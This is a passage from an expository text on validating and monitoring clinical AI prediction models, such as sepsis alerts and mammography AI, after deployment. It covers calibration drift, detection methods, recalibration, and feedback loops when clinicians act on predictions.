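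Approval of a model should be temporary. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues proposed that hospitals replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which every site tests the model before deployment and again at intervals. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, and that a model's usefulness depends on how local staff act on its output. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a particular hospital works, and Youssef and colleagues say that a readmission model that performed equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai should arouse suspicion. They see Epic's decision to refit its sepsis model at each hospital as a move towards their approach.

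In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) also distrust a single good result, because places differ and because of drift over time. The range of thresholds in the four-system study supports this view, since Michigan could not have learned from any single test elsewhere to use a threshold of 14.

Hospitals need external validation as well as repeated local tests. Hundreds of other hospitals learned of the problem with version 1 from the 2021 Michigan study, and many of them lacked the staff to discover it themselves. A published external test also helps a committee reject a poor product before buying it. And a model can pass a local test by relying on a shortcut that happens to work at that hospital, as the chest X-ray study showed. A committee can reasonably demand good external results before it considers a model and good local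 results before it lets the model run.

The invented hospital could repeat the local test every year and after every update. The scores would already be in its log, so the work would mostly take an analyst's time. Results collected after go-live need more careful interpretation because clinicians will be acting on the alerts.

Small hospitals would struggle to validate a model alone. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months, or about nine a month each, and only 31 cases under the CDC's definition. They could rely on the larger group's data and analysts, but an independent hospital of that size would need to run the model silently for about a year to measure its sensitivity to within ten percentage points.

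An editorial published with the 2021 study said that health systems must support data scientists who can do this work, according to Fierce Healthcare. Few small hospitals could justify hiring a data scientist for a single model, but several hospitals with the same record system could share an analyst and agree on one outcome definition. Each hospital should still run its own silent trial for a month or so, because a broken data feed at one hospital will not show up in the others' results. Each should also review its own results separately, since pooled figures could hide a site where the model fails.

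If the model works, delaying its use harms patients. In the earlier example, nine of the invented hospital's sepsis patients a month got an alert before the first order. If one in ten of those alerts would save a life, a three-month silent trial would lead to about three avoidable deaths. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, Epic's director of nursing informatics cites a study by MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University as evidence that sepsis alerts help patients.

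This is a good argument for a shorter trial when there is strong evidence from other hospitals that the model helps. It is much weaker for a sepsis model whose effect on deaths is uncertain, because the three lives are saved only if the warnings change treatment in time. If the model turns out to work badly at this hospital, going live three months early will have wasted staff time and perhaps harmed patients.

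The committee can reduce the delay without shortening the test. The analyst can run the model on old records while the lawyers negotiate the contract, and nurses can train during the silent trial. The committee should set a decision date when the trial starts, so that a useful model does not go unused for lack of a scheduled meeting. A hospital still on version 1 of Epic's model can run version 2 silently alongside it, so its patients keep whatever protection the old alerts give them until the committee decides.

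## Watching inputs and calibration after go-live

A hospital's laboratory, wards and software keep changing after a model passes its local test. Once the alerts are live, the hospital can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs (scores and alerts), and the patients' later outcomes. Monitoring can reveal a broken input within hours and a change in the scores within days or weeks. Evidence from outcomes takes longer because the analyst has to wait for the labels and for enough cases.

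### Three layers of monitoring

| Layer | What the analyst counts | How soon a large change shows | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing fields, late data, unusual values, software versions | Hours to days | A change in the risk that goes with the same values |
| Outputs | Spread of scores, number of alerts | Days to weeks | The usual number of alerts going to the wrong patients |
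| Outcomes | Calibration, sensitivity, PPV | Weeks to years | Faults too recent or too rare to have produced enough cases |

In the earlier example, the invented hospital's laboratory began filing white-cell counts under a new code on 1 March, and the alerts ran until 3 August. The model scores about 33 patients a day. If 10% of patients normally have no white-cell count, about three a day would have a blank field, but on 2 March all 33 would. Anyone who looked at a daily count of blank fields would see the problem without a statistical test. If the IT department repaired the link within a week, about three extra patients would go without a warning, instead of about 50.

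Late data can do similar damage without leaving a field blank. If nurses on one ward enter vital signs at the end of a shift, the model scores their patients on readings that are hours old. The analyst can measure this delay by comparing the time of each reading with the time it reached the model.

The outputs take longer to interpret. If the laboratory fault cut the number of alerts from 100 a month to 80, the analyst would have fairly good evidence by the end of March, since chance alone causes a drop that large in only about one month in 50. But if a flu outbreak brought in sicker patients that month, the number of alerts might stay near 100 while the model missed more of the patients with sepsis.

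The simplest check on outcomes is to repeat the silent trial's comparison of predicted and actual cases. If the invented hospital's model predicts 40 cases in a month, chance can put the real number between about 28 and 52. If it predicts 120 over three months, the range is about 99 to 141. Outcomes are the only direct evidence that the predictions are right, although treatment prompted by an alert can change those outcomes.

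The kind of drift determines which monitoring layer reveals it. Covariate drift is a change in the inputs. Target drift may not show clearly in the inputs, but it worsens calibration. For example, a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk at one where 20% do (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*). Concept drift can leave both inputs and scores unchanged, so the analyst has to look at outcomes. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, soon became outdated because surgical results improved so fast, making patients with the same measurements less likely to die.

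Monthly totals can also hide local faults. If 2% of patients normally lack vital signs and a ward with 50 of the hospital's 1,000 patients stops sending them, the hospital-wide figure rises to only 7%, even though it is 100% on that ward. *TRIAGE* warns that a stable average can conceal drift in a vulnerable group, so the analyst should also count missing fields by ward. A single absurd value, such as a potassium result with the decimal point in the wrong place, will barely change any monthly figure, but Guan and colleagues point out that one bad input can produce a confident but wrong prediction. To catch such errors, the software needs a range check on each value.

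### Four systems over 18 to 24 months

Kopanitsa monitored inputs, outputs and outcomes together in the four deployed systems mentioned earlier. He compared each system's results before deployment with those from its first six months in use and those from later. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

The table gives the results for these three periods in order. The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme.

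| System | What it predicts | Usual label lag | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| B | Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C | A confirmed diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D | An adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

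System A declined in the same way as the sepsis model, system B. Its calibration was clearly worse within six months, but its AUROC fell so little that the change could be chance. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually fails first. System D fits this less well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 in total, the largest drop of the four systems. A committee that monitored only calibration could have underestimated that decline, so committees need to monitor both measures.

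Other research supports the pattern in systems A and B. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study in which seven models for acute kidney injury kept ranking patients well while their predicted risks became less accurate. They report similar findings for models that predict death within 30 days.

Kopanitsa then looked at what changed along with the calibration slope. A standardised coefficient of 0 means no association, and a negative one means that the slope fell as the indicator rose. In system A, the coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late data, but only −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. Missing inputs had a stronger association with the slope than demographics did in all four systems. In system D, the strongest association was with changes in which inputs were available (−0.37).

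The missing data in systems A and B were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished staff forms. These are the inputs most likely to show that a patient has just become worse. A hospital that monitored only its patients' age and sex would probably have missed the cause.

These results come from a single organisation's anonymous systems and are weak evidence about causes. The data are monthly, so each system provides at most 24 points, which is few for separating the effects of several indicators that may all have worsened together. Missing inputs and poor calibration could also have a common cause, such as a new record system or an overcrowded ward. The associations therefore do not prove that missing data caused the decline in calibration, or that restoring the data would reverse it. Kopanitsa reports that the input problems appeared before or alongside the loss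 of calibration, but does not say how many weeks of warning they gave.

Even so, the case for daily input checks doesn't depend on the exact coefficients. Counting missing and late inputs takes little work, and a hospital would want to repair a broken data feed even if it hadn't yet harmed calibration.

### What a slope of 0.71 means for patients

To measure calibration, an analyst converts each predicted risk *p* to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A logistic regression on the patients' real outcomes then gives two numbers, the intercept and the slope:

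log-odds of observed risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. *Perioperative risk scores* illustrates a slope below 1 with a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose real risk is 25%.

In its last period, system A had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. For a predicted risk of 5%, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053, and the log-odds are −2.94. Multiplying by 0.71 and subtracting 0.36 gives −2.45, which converts back to a risk of about 8%. A predicted risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the result is the intercept, −0.36, which converts to a risk of about 41%. The table repeats the calculation for other risks and periods.

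| Predicted risk | Observed risk before deployment | Observed risk in the first six months | Observed risk after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 46% | 41% |
| 80% | 81% | 74% | 65% |

After six months, system A's predictions were too low for patients whose risk was below about 22% and too high for those above that. Only about 9% of its predictions were followed by a transfer to intensive care, so most scores were probably in the range where it underestimated risk. If the invented hospital's model had drifted this far, a patient with a real risk of 15% would score 12.6%, which is below the 15% alert threshold, so no alert would go out.

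This calculation assumes that Kopanitsa fitted the intercept and slope together, which he does not specify. Some analysts instead fit the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. An intercept of −0.36 would then mean that the predictions were too high on average, which could reverse the conclusion for many low-risk patients. A hospital's monitoring report should state which method the analyst used and preferably include a table like the one above.

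The AUROC does not measure this kind of error, as with the halved scores in the earlier example, because correcting every score would leave the patients in the same order. System A's AUROC did fall from 0.82 to 0.78, which means the model had also become worse at ranking patients, and correcting the percentages would not fix that.

### How software detects drift

An analyst could recalculate the slope and intercept every quarter, but a fault that began in January might then go unnoticed until April. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, developed a system that updates its estimate as each outcome arrives. It works in four steps:

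1. The software keeps a calibration curve, which gives the observed risk for every predicted risk. When a patient's outcome arrives, the software adjusts the curve slightly. If a patient with a score of 20% develops sepsis, the curve rises a little near 20%. If she does not, it falls a little.
2. For each patient, the software records the gap between the score and the curve.
3. The software keeps these gaps in a window of recent patients and compares the older part of the window with the newer part, trying many places to split it. While the two parts agree, the window grows.
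4. If the gap has grown by more than chance would explain, the software reports drift and drops the older patients from the window.

Suppose the average gap at the invented hospital was one percentage point over 6,000 patients and four points over the next 3,000. The software would drop the first 6,000 and keep the later 3,000, about 120 of whom had sepsis. An analyst could then use the 3,000 to correct the model. In Davis and colleagues' simulations, the patients kept were mostly from after the drift began.

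The system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the researchers work, describes it as a way to alert health IT teams. But it needs outcome labels, so those teams would need another way to detect drift in models whose labels take years to arrive.

Inputs can be monitored without labels. A two-sample test compares inputs from a reference period with recent ones. Guan and colleagues define this as testing whether P<sub>ref</sub>(*X*) = P<sub>cur</sub>(*X*), where *X* is the inputs. The software calculates a distance between the two distributions and signals a shift if that distance exceeds a limit.

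For a missing field, the distance can be the difference in the percentage of patients without a value. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients had no lactate result in the reference month and 14% of 1,000 have none this month. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that large only about six times in 1,000. At a hospital with 200 patients a month, the same rise could easily be chance. In a network with 100,000 patients a month, even a rise from 10% to 10.4% would be statistically significant, although it would hardly matter to patient care. The analyst therefore has to look at the size of the change as well as the test result.

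For a measurement such as pulse, the analyst can compare the share of patients below each possible value in a reference month and in the current month. If 60% had a pulse below 90 in the reference month and 48% do now, the gap at that value is 12 points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest such gap. With 1,000 patients in each month, chance alone seldom produces a largest gap of more than about six points.

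Testing inputs one at a time can miss changes in the relationships between them. An analyst can instead train a small model to predict which period a record came from. If it does better than chance on records it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. The chest X-ray study used the same idea when it trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* tested monitoring without labels on data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. It detected shifts linked to demographics, hospital type, where patients were admitted from, and important laboratory tests. For imaging, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes methods that look for changes in the AI's predictions, alone or combined with the images' technical data. Some use control charts that add up small deviations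 over time to help detect a slow decline.

An analyst can also estimate accuracy before the labels arrive by treating each score as the patient's true risk. If the scores of all 1,000 patients at the invented hospital add up to 40, the analyst expects 40 cases. If the 100 flagged patients' scores add up to 30, the estimated sensitivity is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

This estimate fails when the scores themselves are wrong. Suppose a fault lowers them, so that all the scores add up to 28 and those of the flagged patients add up to 21. The estimated sensitivity is still 75%. But if 40 patients have sepsis and the model flags 20 of them, the true sensitivity is 50%. The 75% is therefore useless as a measure of sensitivity, though the fall in the total from 40 to 28 is a useful warning that something has changed.

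### An upgrade that tripled an AI system's recalls

The mammography upgrade mentioned earlier took place at NHS Grampian's breast-screening service in Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial AI system called Mia on 55,916 past screens from five mammography units of the same make and model. The AI was not yet in use there, so its errors did not affect anyone's care.

At the threshold its vendor had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the service had recalled 5.0%. So the vendor used 16,204 of the screens to choose a local threshold.

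With that threshold, the AI's recall rate jumped at four of the five units, on different dates. The technical data stored with the images showed that each of the four had moved from version 1.7 of its software to version 1.8 when its rate jumped. The fifth unit, which was mobile, kept the old version. The AI's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% with the old software and between 24% and 39% with the new.

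The first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout, so the upgrade had no clear effect on how a person read the same images. A change in the women being screened is also an unlikely explanation, because the jumps happened at different times at different units.

In routine use, counting recalls would have exposed the problem quickly. If a service screens 50 women a day and the AI's recall rate rises from 10% to 30%, recalls go from about five a day to 15. Staff would notice within days, whereas a count of interval cancers would take years to reveal the change. Counting recalls would also reveal an upgrade that pushed the scores down, which is more dangerous because the AI would miss cancers without creating extra work.

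The researchers solved the problem by setting two thresholds, 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new. The overall recall rate fell to 13.0%, and the AI would still have recalled 91.4% of the women whose cancers the service had found at screening. But the second threshold was hard to choose because so few cancers had been found since the upgrade. The vendor needed 35 more, which a single screening service might take months to find.

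Upgrades like this are likely to be common. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected data on 498 UK mammography systems for *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*. Each of the seven mammography models had two to seven versions of its workstation software in use, and the settings for image processing and X-ray dose also varied. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that a change in image processing can be barely visible to people and still greatly alter an AI system's recalls.

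Each image file includes the version of the workstation software, so a hospital can log the version with every score and start a new count when it changes. The image-processing settings are harder to monitor because each manufacturer stores them in a different place. The hospital's medical physicists could help identify the right fields, and the engineers who install upgrades should tell the analyst before each one.

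Two other 2026 studies support the need for local thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms and then ran it at 12 NHS sites without affecting care. The live images differed enough that the system needed a new threshold. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each of three devices had its own threshold.

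### When input alarms mislead

Inputs can change without making a model less accurate. Suppose the invented hospital opens a maternity ward. The average patient becomes younger, and a two-sample test will detect the change. In pure covariate drift, though, the risk for any given set of inputs stays the same, so a model that already predicts young women's risks correctly may be as well calibrated as before. However, the model may have seen too few young women in training to learn their risks.

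*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on X-rays, using both the natural drift caused by the arrival of COVID-19 and artificial drifts. Detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics. The model's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had drifted. The paper sensibly gives this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance. For the same reason, a committee can't treat an input alarm as proof that the model has become less accurate.

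Input monitoring can also miss a real decline. In Kopanitsa's study, demographic changes had little association with calibration in any of the four systems, so a hospital that watched only those changes would have had little warning. Tests on input data can miss concept drift entirely. If a new treatment halves the risk of death from sepsis, patients may arrive with the same pulse, temperature and blood results as before, and the model will give them the same scores. The hospital can learn only from outcomes that the predicted risk of death is now twice the real one.

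An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. The analyst can check how much the model depends on the affected input by running it on old records with that field blank and counting how many alerts disappear. If 30 of 100 disappear, the hospital has good reason to act before any outcome data arrive. If none do, it can repair the field at the next convenient time. Kopanitsa recommends a similar order, with input and workflow data as the early warning and outcomes as confirmation. When the hospital sets its stop conditions, it has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm and how many false alarms staff can handle.

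### Recalibrating or retraining

The hospital should fix any problems with the data before changing the model. If the invented hospital adjusted its sepsis model to make up for the missing white-cell counts, the scores would become wrong again as soon as the laboratory link was fixed. The adjustment also couldn't restore the information in the counts, so some patients with sepsis would still be hard to tell from those without it.

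If the data feeds are sound and the model is still inaccurate, the hospital or vendor can choose from several corrections. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* compared several for patients in hospital with COVID-19. From the smallest change to the largest, they include:

- adjusting only the intercept, which raises or lowers every patient's risk;
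- adjusting the intercept and slope, which also corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious;
- retraining the model with the same inputs, which gives each input a new weight;
- retraining it with a new choice of inputs.

Adjusting only the intercept is exactly right when a condition becomes more or less common but patients with it look the same as before, and so do patients without it. If sepsis rises from 10% to 20% of patients in this way, the overall odds go from 0.11 to 0.25, so each patient's odds need multiplying by 2.25. A predicted risk of 10% becomes 20%, and a predicted risk of 50% becomes 69%. In the regression formula, this means adding 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25, to the intercept.

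System A would need a new slope as well. The formula with 0.71 and −0.36 would change its old scores of 5% and 50% to 8% and 41%. A hospital that can't change a vendor's scores could get the same alerts by moving its threshold. At the invented hospital, lowering the threshold from 15% to 12.6% would flag exactly the patients whose corrected risk is at least 15%. The percentages on the screen would still be wrong, so this is a poor solution if doctors use those percentages to choose a treatment.

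Recalibration usually needs less data than retraining because it estimates only one or two numbers. It also preserves the ranking, so system A's AUROC would stay at 0.78. If that is too low for the hospital's purpose, the model needs retraining or replacement.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies it tested. Recalibration's results also depended less on how often updates happened and how many months of data they used. It is therefore a good first choice for a hospital with few analysts.

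However, frequent updates can make a model worse when the data have not changed. In a simulation where the event rate stayed constant, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method made calibration worse than leaving the model alone, because each update fitted some random variation in the latest data. When the event rate rose or fell, the calibration of the model without updates worsened over time. Frequent recalibration can still help, because hospital data often change. But a hospital should have some evidence of drift before it updates a model, and should check that the update improves predictions for patients whose data the update did not use.

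Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test for choosing between possible model updates. The test accounts for the uncertainty in small samples, which helps hospitals avoid choosing a complicated update that only fits random variation in the latest patients.

A short window of recent data reflects current practice but contains few cases, while a longer one may include patients from before the change. The COVID-19 study used the latest 2,000 patients. At the invented hospital, that would be two months of data with about 80 sepsis cases, which might be enough to roughly adjust the intercept but is very little for retraining a model with hundreds of inputs.

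Retraining can be worth the effort after a large change. In the Toronto study, models that learned from new data whenever the monitoring detected drift performed significantly better during the pandemic. But Guan and colleagues warn that a model can lose what it has learned when it trains on new patients. If the latest two months include no transplant patients with sepsis, a retrained model may become worse at recognising them, and two more months without such patients would not reveal the problem. The developer can reduce this risk by including older examples of rare cases in the retraining data.

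A retrained model needs the same local validation as a new one, including a silent trial alongside the old version. A recalibrated model needs less, but the committee should at least check how many alerts the nurses will now get, since lowering the threshold from 15% to 12.6% will increase the number. The hospital should log both the original and the corrected scores, with the date of each correction. Otherwise, an analyst who sees the scores change will have to work out whether the patients changed or somebody adjusted the model.

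## Judging accuracy when clinicians act on the predictions

During a silent trial nobody acts on the scores, so patients' outcomes are a fair test of them. Once the model is in use, doctors start antibiotics in response to alerts, and some patients who would have developed sepsis no longer do. The hospital cannot record what would have happened without the alert. Researchers call it performative prediction when people act on a prediction and so change the outcome. Unlike confounding in the training data, this problem begins only when clinicians start using the model.

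Any monitoring figure that uses outcomes can therefore make a useful model look faulty or a harmful one look accurate.

### A useful alert can make the model look wrong

Suppose the invented hospital's model flags 100 patients a month and predicts a 30% risk of sepsis for each. Without early treatment, 30 of them would develop it. The alerts prompt doctors to treat infections sooner, which cuts the number to 15. Another 10 cases occur among the 900 unflagged patients, the same number as before.

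| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases the model predicts | 40 | 40 |
| Sepsis cases in the record | 40 | 25 |
| PPV | 30 of 100, or 30% | 15 of 100, or 15% |
| Measured sensitivity | 30 of 40, or 75% | 15 of 25, or 60% |

The figures get worse because the alerts work. The model now seems to predict twice the true risk for flagged patients. The total of 25 cases is also below the range of 28 to 52 expected from chance alone, so ordinary calibration monitoring would report a fault.

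An analyst who takes this at face value will recalibrate the model, lowering the flagged patients' scores from 30% to 15%. The hospital sends alerts only for scores above 15%, so none of the 100 patients gets one. Doctors no longer give them early treatment, and the number of cases goes back up to 30. At the next update, the analyst finds that patients with a score of 15% fall ill 30% of the time and doubles their scores back to 30%. If the hospital updates the model every quarter, it will have alerts in alternate quarters, with 45 extra cases in each quarter without them. Real scores would be more spread out, so only patients who used to score between 15% and 30% would lose their alerts.

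*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with QRISK3. A high score leads a doctor to prescribe a statin, which lowers the patient's risk. A new version of the score trained on data from such patients would underestimate the risk of similar people who had not yet taken a statin.

The analyst can start with a simple comparison of flagged and unflagged patients. If the alerts caused the drop, the flagged patients will have 15 cases instead of 30, while the others will still have about 10. If sepsis has become rarer across the hospital, both numbers should fall. This comparison can't rule out drift, because drift can also affect mainly the high scores. In Kopanitsa's system A, high scores came to overstate the risk, which could be partly due to drift and partly due to patients avoiding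 intensive care because staff acted on the score.

An AI system that reads mammograms can affect whether a woman's cancer is found, though not whether she already has it. Women it does not flag may not get a biopsy, so a cancer it missed may stay out of the record for years. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, note that statisticians described this "verification bias" in diagnostic tests as early as 1983.

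### A harmful model can look accurate

Doctors sometimes use a score to decide who should not be treated, because the treatment is scarce or seems futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to offer palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and the hospital treats only patients with good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

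Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive six months. Without it, 60 and 20 would survive. Under the new policy, the patients with fast-growing tumours go without radiotherapy because the model predicts poor survival for them, and 20 more of them die within six months. The AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups, so a committee that looked only at the AUROC would judge the model a success.

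van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a few conditions hold. In their simplified setting, the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital used to treat either everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never does harm and the hospital gives it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC cannot fall after go-live. Whether patients benefit depends on what the hospital did before. Taking an effective treatment away from people with a poor outlook harms them, while giving a new one to people with a good outlook helps them, and the AUROC rises in both cases.

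| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

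A sepsis alert is closest to the top row of the table, so a lower AUROC after go-live could mean that the alert is working. In that case, a committee that switched the model off because of the drop would be removing something that helped. But the committee can't determine the cause from the table alone, because drift also lowers the AUROC and real hospitals treat some sepsis patients early without any alert.

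The proof does not depend on how accurate the model was on past patients, so good results in external validation cannot guarantee that acting on the scores will help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated what would happen across a range of plausible treatment effects. They found harmful models with a stable or rising AUROC under ordinary conditions, even where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so their work does not show how often hospitals cause such harm.

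A calibration check would have exposed the radiotherapy problem at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the analyst then recalibrated the model to 20%, it would fit the new data perfectly, and doctors would have even more reason to think treatment futile.

van Amsterdam and colleagues have a further result that may surprise a committee. In their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after go-live is useless for treatment decisions. If the outcomes still match the old predictions, then either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. At the invented hospital, a steady 40 predicted cases and 40 real ones could mean that nurses are ignoring the alerts.

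The result applies only to the outcome the model predicts. If alerts prompt early antibiotics that save patients' lives, but those patients are still diagnosed with sepsis, calibration for sepsis can stay perfect while the alerts do a lot of good. So the committee should also track the outcome treatment is meant to improve, such as deaths, and check whether treatment has changed.

### Retraining and several models in use together

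Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated what happens when hospitals retrain models on patients whose care the models have influenced. They used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results.

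| What the simulated hospital did | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Used a model for death, then retrained it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a model for kidney injury, then built a new one for death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The team kept the retrained model's sensitivity fixed at 90% (Gotkine, 2023, HealthDay), so the loss appeared as extra false alerts. If the invented hospital's model had a specificity of 80%, it would send 192 false alerts a month among the 960 patients without sepsis. If that specificity fell by a fifth, to 64%, the model would send about 346.

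Acting on one model's predictions can make another model less accurate, because one illness can lead to another. If staff act on a kidney alert and the patient recovers, they may also have prevented her death. Her record then shows alarming kidney results followed by survival, and a new model trained on many such records to predict death will underestimate the danger of those results. This can happen even if the hospital has never used a model to predict death before.

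These results are simulated, and their wide ranges suggest that much depends on how often clinicians follow the scores and how well treatment works. Hospitals may still have reason to retrain. The Mount Sinai researchers acknowledge that retraining can help at first when conditions have changed, and the Toronto study found that it did help during the pandemic. But a committee needs one list of all models in use, with their start dates, and a record of which patients' care each model may have influenced. Vaid's team recommends that hospitals track those patients.

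### Withholding alerts from a random share of patients

Withholding a few alerts is the most direct way to find out what happens without them. The software picks one flagged patient in ten at random and sends no alert for that patient, whom staff treat as they would have before the model. Chislett and colleagues call such patients a hold-out set. If nurses see only the alerts and never the scores, the invented hospital needs to randomise only the flagged patients, since the others get no alert anyway.

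In ten months the hospital would withhold 100 alerts. About 30 of those patients would develop sepsis, or 30%, compared with 15% of the 900 flagged patients whose nurses got an alert. Allowing for chance, the 30% could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, still well above 15%. The analyst can conclude that the original scores were right and that the alerts work. Withholding the 100 alerts would lead to 15 extra cases of sepsis. Withholding half of all alerts would give the same number of patients in two months, with the same 15 extra cases. The mistaken recalibration described earlier causes that many extra cases every month.

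A hospital can also retrain the model on its hold-out set. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing the size of the set and tries it on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A set that is too small makes the updated score inaccurate for everyone, but each person added to the set goes without the benefit of the current score. A hospital a fifth the size of the invented one would withhold only two alerts a month, so it would need more than four years to withhold 100.

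Many clinicians will object that a doctor owes her patient an accurate warning if one is available. Chislett and colleagues accept that withholding it may wrong that patient, but they argue that without a hold-out set, each update can make the score worse for everybody, with no upper limit on the harm. Patients in the hold-out set still get usual care and can have any treatment that other patients can. Relying on volunteers would respect people's choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model would be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues also accept that a hold-out set may be unethical, even with patients' consent, if leaving them untreated could harm them.

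Their reply is convincing while nobody knows whether the alerts help, as with many sepsis models, but it is much weaker once there is good evidence that they do. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite research showing that a sepsis system called TREWS reduced hospital deaths and led doctors to order antibiotics sooner. A hospital with such a system would struggle to justify withholding one alert in ten indefinitely.

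The hospital could instead withhold alerts only for scores just above the threshold, say from 15% to 20%, and always send them for higher scores. Patients near the threshold probably have the least to gain from an alert, and they are the first to lose it if the analyst lowers the scores by mistake. The plan should still have a fixed end date and the approval of the hospital's ethics committee.

### Starting the alerts ward by ward

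A hospital can also switch on the alerts ward by ward, in random order. Until a ward's turn comes, its patients show what happens under usual care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model, the best test of whether using it is safe. Few hospitals can train every ward in the same week, so a staggered start may cause little extra delay.

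If five of the invented hospital's ten wards start the alerts three months after the rest, about 23 patients whom the alerts would have protected will develop sepsis. The delay is easier to defend than a hold-out set because nobody loses alerts they were already getting. But the comparison is weaker, because ten wards are a small sample and one ward with unusually sick patients can distort it. Doctors who rotate between wards may also carry new habits into wards that haven't started. Once every ward has started, no comparison group remains, so a staggered rollout can't help an analyst who suspects a problem two years later.

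Comparing the months before go-live with the months after requires no delay. But if a milder winter or a new antibiotic guideline reduced sepsis at the same time, the comparison would make that reduction look like an effect of the model.

### Asking clinicians for their plan before they see the score

ACP Internist reports that Vaid's team wants hospitals to track how and when predictions influence decisions. One way is to ask doctors whether they intend to treat a patient before they see the score. Suppose the model flags 100 patients. Doctors would have treated 40 of them anyway, treat another 50 after seeing the scores, and leave ten untreated. The model could have changed the outcome for at most those 50 additional patients, so the analyst can count the other 50 as having had usual care.

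This method only partly solves the problem, because the answers don't show what would have happened to the 50 patients whose treatment changed. At half a minute each, asking about all 1,000 patients would also take more than eight hours a month, though a random sample would be enough. The method suits decisions that a doctor makes once, such as whether to operate or discharge. It is harder to use with a sepsis model that recalculates every few minutes, because the alert may come when nobody is thinking about the patient, so there is no natural moment to ask.

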